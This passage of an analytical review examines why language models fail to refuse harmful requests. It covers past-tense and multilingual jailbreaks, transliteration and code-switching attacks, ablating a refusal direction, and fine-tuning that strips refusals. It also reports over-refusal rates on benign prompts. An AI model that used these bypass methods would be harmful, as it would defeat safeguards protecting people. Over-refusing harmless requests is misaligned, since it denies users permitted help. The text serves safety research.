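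When refusals made up 5 percent or more of the mixture, the model also refused many more harmless requests, so part of the improvement could come from a general rise in refusals. The 2 percent mixture is better evidence of a specific effect, because the model refused only three more harmless requests out of 100.

However, the paper mentions no past-tense versions of the harmless requests. If the added training had taught the model to refuse nearly every question about how people did things in the past, this test could miss it. Adding harmless past-tense requests would show whether the model had learned to refuse only the harmful questions about the past or such questions in general.

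### Why a remedy does not identify the cause

Added training can make up for a weakness that a lack of such training didn't cause, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that a lack of aspirin didn't cause. Suppose developers had already trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on many refusals of past-tense questions, but had also rewarded it for helping historians. Training it on another 394 refusals could outweigh that reward and produce the same drop in unsafe answers.

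The experiment had no control training set, so we also cannot tell which property of the 394 examples mattered. The examples were in the past tense, but they were also refusals, were phrased as questions, and covered the same ten categories of harm as the test requests. Each of the following training sets would test a different possibility.

| Control training set | What it would test |
|---|---|
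| The ordinary conversations alone | Whether further training changes refusals by itself |
| 394 refusals of the same requests as direct commands | Whether any added refusals on these topics would work |
| 394 refusals of present-tense questions | Whether the question form matters more than the tense |
| The past-tense refusals plus answers to harmless past-tense questions | Whether the model can learn to refuse only the harmful ones |

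The set of direct commands would be the most informative. If it also lowered the rate of unsafe answers to past-tense questions to 24 percent, the repair would not need past-tense examples. If it had almost no effect, the repair would depend on the form of the examples.

That would not show whether a lack of refusals of past-tense requests caused the original failure. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with those refusals in its safety training and one without. Klerings and colleagues came closer to this test with their version of Llama whose safety examples were all commands, because the gap in its training data is known. Comparing that model with a copy trained on the same number of refusals, spread across commands and questions, would show how much of its weakness on questions came from the gap.

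### Adding refusals in many languages

Researchers can also test the missing-examples explanation by adding refusals in some languages to the training data and looking for improvement in others. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, created a large collection of prompts for this purpose. They had a language model replace the phrases that make an English request harmful with labelled gaps, then translate the resulting template. The template is harmless without those phrases, so the translator is unlikely to refuse.

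Filling the gaps gives three kinds of prompt in each language. The translated version uses general harmful terms, and the benign twin uses harmless ones. The localized version names something from the local culture, such as an extremist group. The table gives average percentages for 200 requests from HarmBench in up to 60 languages.

| Model | Original English, unsafe | Translated, unsafe | Localized, unsafe | Benign twins refused |
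|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

The first two columns differ in more than language, because the original English requests did not use the templates. English prompts built from templates in the same way would be a fairer baseline.

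The comparison between general and local terms is cleaner because the rest of the wording stayed the same. Both kinds of term produced unsafe answers about equally often, but only 40 to 45 percent of the requests that failed with at least one kind failed with both. Neuwinger and colleagues infer that local terms expose failures that translation misses. But swapping one general term for another also changed many outcomes, so the failures from two sets of general terms might overlap just as little.

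The refusal rates for benign twins are probably higher than the true rates at which the models refuse harmless requests. Human raters agreed with 91 percent of the harmful labels but only 65 percent of the benign ones, so some of the refusals may have been justified.

Neuwinger and colleagues then trained smaller models on refusals and helpful answers built from a separate set of requests. In a second stage, they trained each model to prefer the better of its own answers. The table shows the multilingual HarmBench results before and after both stages. The last column is a rough calculation of $d'$, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests. The calculation counts every answer as a refusal unless it was scored as unsafe.

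| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Benign twins refused (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 2.5 → 3.7 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 2.7 → 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 2.7 → 3.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 2.7 → 2.7 |

Three of the models became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Olmo also gave far fewer unsafe answers, but on this test only because it became more likely to refuse both kinds. Its $d'$ did rise from 2.9 to 3.5 on held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so some of what it learned may apply only to prompts of that kind.

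Unsafe answers fell almost as much in languages absent from the added training data as in languages it included. This is evidence against the simplest missing-examples explanation, that a model fails to refuse in a language because its safety training had no refusals in that language. The result is still consistent with a broader version, in which refusals in many languages teach a model to refuse in others. More refusals in any language, including English, might also have reduced unsafe answers. An English-only training set of the same size would test this, but the main results do not include one.

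### Measuring and changing a model's internal activity

Two models can give the same unsafe answer for different reasons, and measurements inside them can sometimes show the difference. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers average the activations for many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

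$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result is a direction in activation space. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is this direction scaled to length 1, the projection $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$ measures how far an activation $\mathbf{x}$ lies along it. When refused prompts have larger projections than answered ones, the projection correlates with refusal. It might control refusal or only accompany something else that does.

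An intervention changes the activation and checks whether the answer changes. Researchers can remove the direction or add more of it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. With only two numbers, for example, let $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{x} = (5, 5)$. The projection is 7, and removing the direction leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection is zero.

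*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing a single direction, known as the refusal direction, from chat models' activations made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

This shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that a particular change of wording works by weakening it. To show that, researchers have to measure the wording's effect inside the model and then reverse that effect. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for role play, and refusals returned when they reversed some of the internal changes the role-play text caused.

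### Recognizing harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps. In three open models from 2023 and 2024, activations at the end of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

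Zhao and colleagues showed that the two directions do different things by appending a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction made the models more likely to refuse, but the answer generally stayed "No", so their assessment of the request had not changed.

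Attacks also differed in which signal they lowered. Some persuasive rewrites lowered the harmfulness signal, as expected if the model fails to recognize that the request is harmful. Other attacks, such as prompt templates, lowered the refusal signal but sometimes left the harmfulness signal high. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to cover every surface effect.

Zhao and colleagues then trained models to comply with harmful requests, using 50 to 400 examples. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal barely changed. If training can remove refusals without changing recognition, it may also add refusals without changing recognition. Training on the past-tense refusals could have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to decline a certain kind of question without improving its recognition of harm.

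### One refusal direction, many languages

A model that refuses less often in Korean than in English may never have learned to refuse in Korean. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested a related idea by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of the harmful requests in English, 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba.

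Removing a refusal direction calculated only from English prompts greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also generally raised compliance to around 90 percent or more. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages and from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba. Because these are interventions, they are strong evidence that the models use much the same mechanism to refuse in different languages. When a model refuses less often in one language, the mechanism is probably present but not triggered.

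Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger is weaker outside English because the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts are less distinct. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares how close each activation is to its own group and to the other group. Higher scores mean clearer separation. For Llama, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese.

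However, the ranking of those four languages does not fit the explanation. German had the lowest score, yet Llama complied with only 3.5 percent of harmful German requests. Yoruba had the highest score and by far the most compliance. Wang and colleagues note that a tight cluster of harmful prompts can raise the Yoruba score even when the groups are poorly separated. If so, the score cannot show which languages will fail. The Yoruba translations were also the least faithful by one measure of meaning, so translation errors may explain part of the result.

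### Separating the two steps across kinds of linguistic change

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, looked for both kinds of failure, missed harm and missing refusal, in three small open models. They gave each of 385 harmful requests a benign twin and applied four changes in 18 languages:

- translation of the whole prompt;
- code-switching, which translates only the words that distinguish the harmful request from its twin;
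- transliteration, which writes the translated prompt in another alphabet;
- round-trip translation, which translates the prompt into the language, back into English and into the language again.

Ordinary translation succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B about 8 percent of the time in the five languages with the most training text and over 70 percent of the time in those with less. Writing Korean in Latin letters succeeded 98 and 99 percent of the time on two models. The success rate of code-switching varied less across languages.

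These rates count any answer as a success if it is not a refusal and passes simple checks on language, length and characters, so an irrelevant answer in fluent Korean would count. Some of the transliteration figures for Qwen 2.5 7B also conflict. Yoruba's rate is reported as 0 percent and 38 points below the English baseline, which puts the baseline at 38 percent. Russian's rate is reported as 48 points below the same baseline, which would make it negative.

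Ifebi and colleagues measured recognition with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell harmful prompts from their harmless twins using the model's activations. They scored it by how often it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The score was at least 0.85 for most languages, including Turkish and Hindi, even where models often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that models usually detect the harm, but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to trigger a refusal. They also conclude that models often fail to detect the harm in the languages with the least training text.

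The probe results are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and it may have learned to spot alarming words instead of harm. The requests come from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates, so the probe may also have been tested on near-copies of its training prompts. The published probe scores cover only ordinary translation, so the explanations for code-switching and transliteration have less support.

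The results also differ across the three models. In Aya Expanse 8B and Llama, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal, with correlations of −0.79 and −0.68. In Qwen, the two signals tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.53. Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that their causal account "remains correlational" and leave interventions to future work.

Even a successful intervention would show where in the model the failure occurs, but not what in training caused it. Weak recognition of harm in Yoruba, for example, could come from too little Yoruba in pretraining, too little in safety training, or both. An experiment could investigate the cause by training one copy of an open model on refusals of past-tense requests and a control copy on refusals of direct commands, and measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals in each copy before and after training.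 If only the past-tense examples reduced unsafe answers and the harmfulness signal stayed the same, they would have strengthened the step from recognition to refusal. If the harmfulness signal also rose, they would have improved recognition too.
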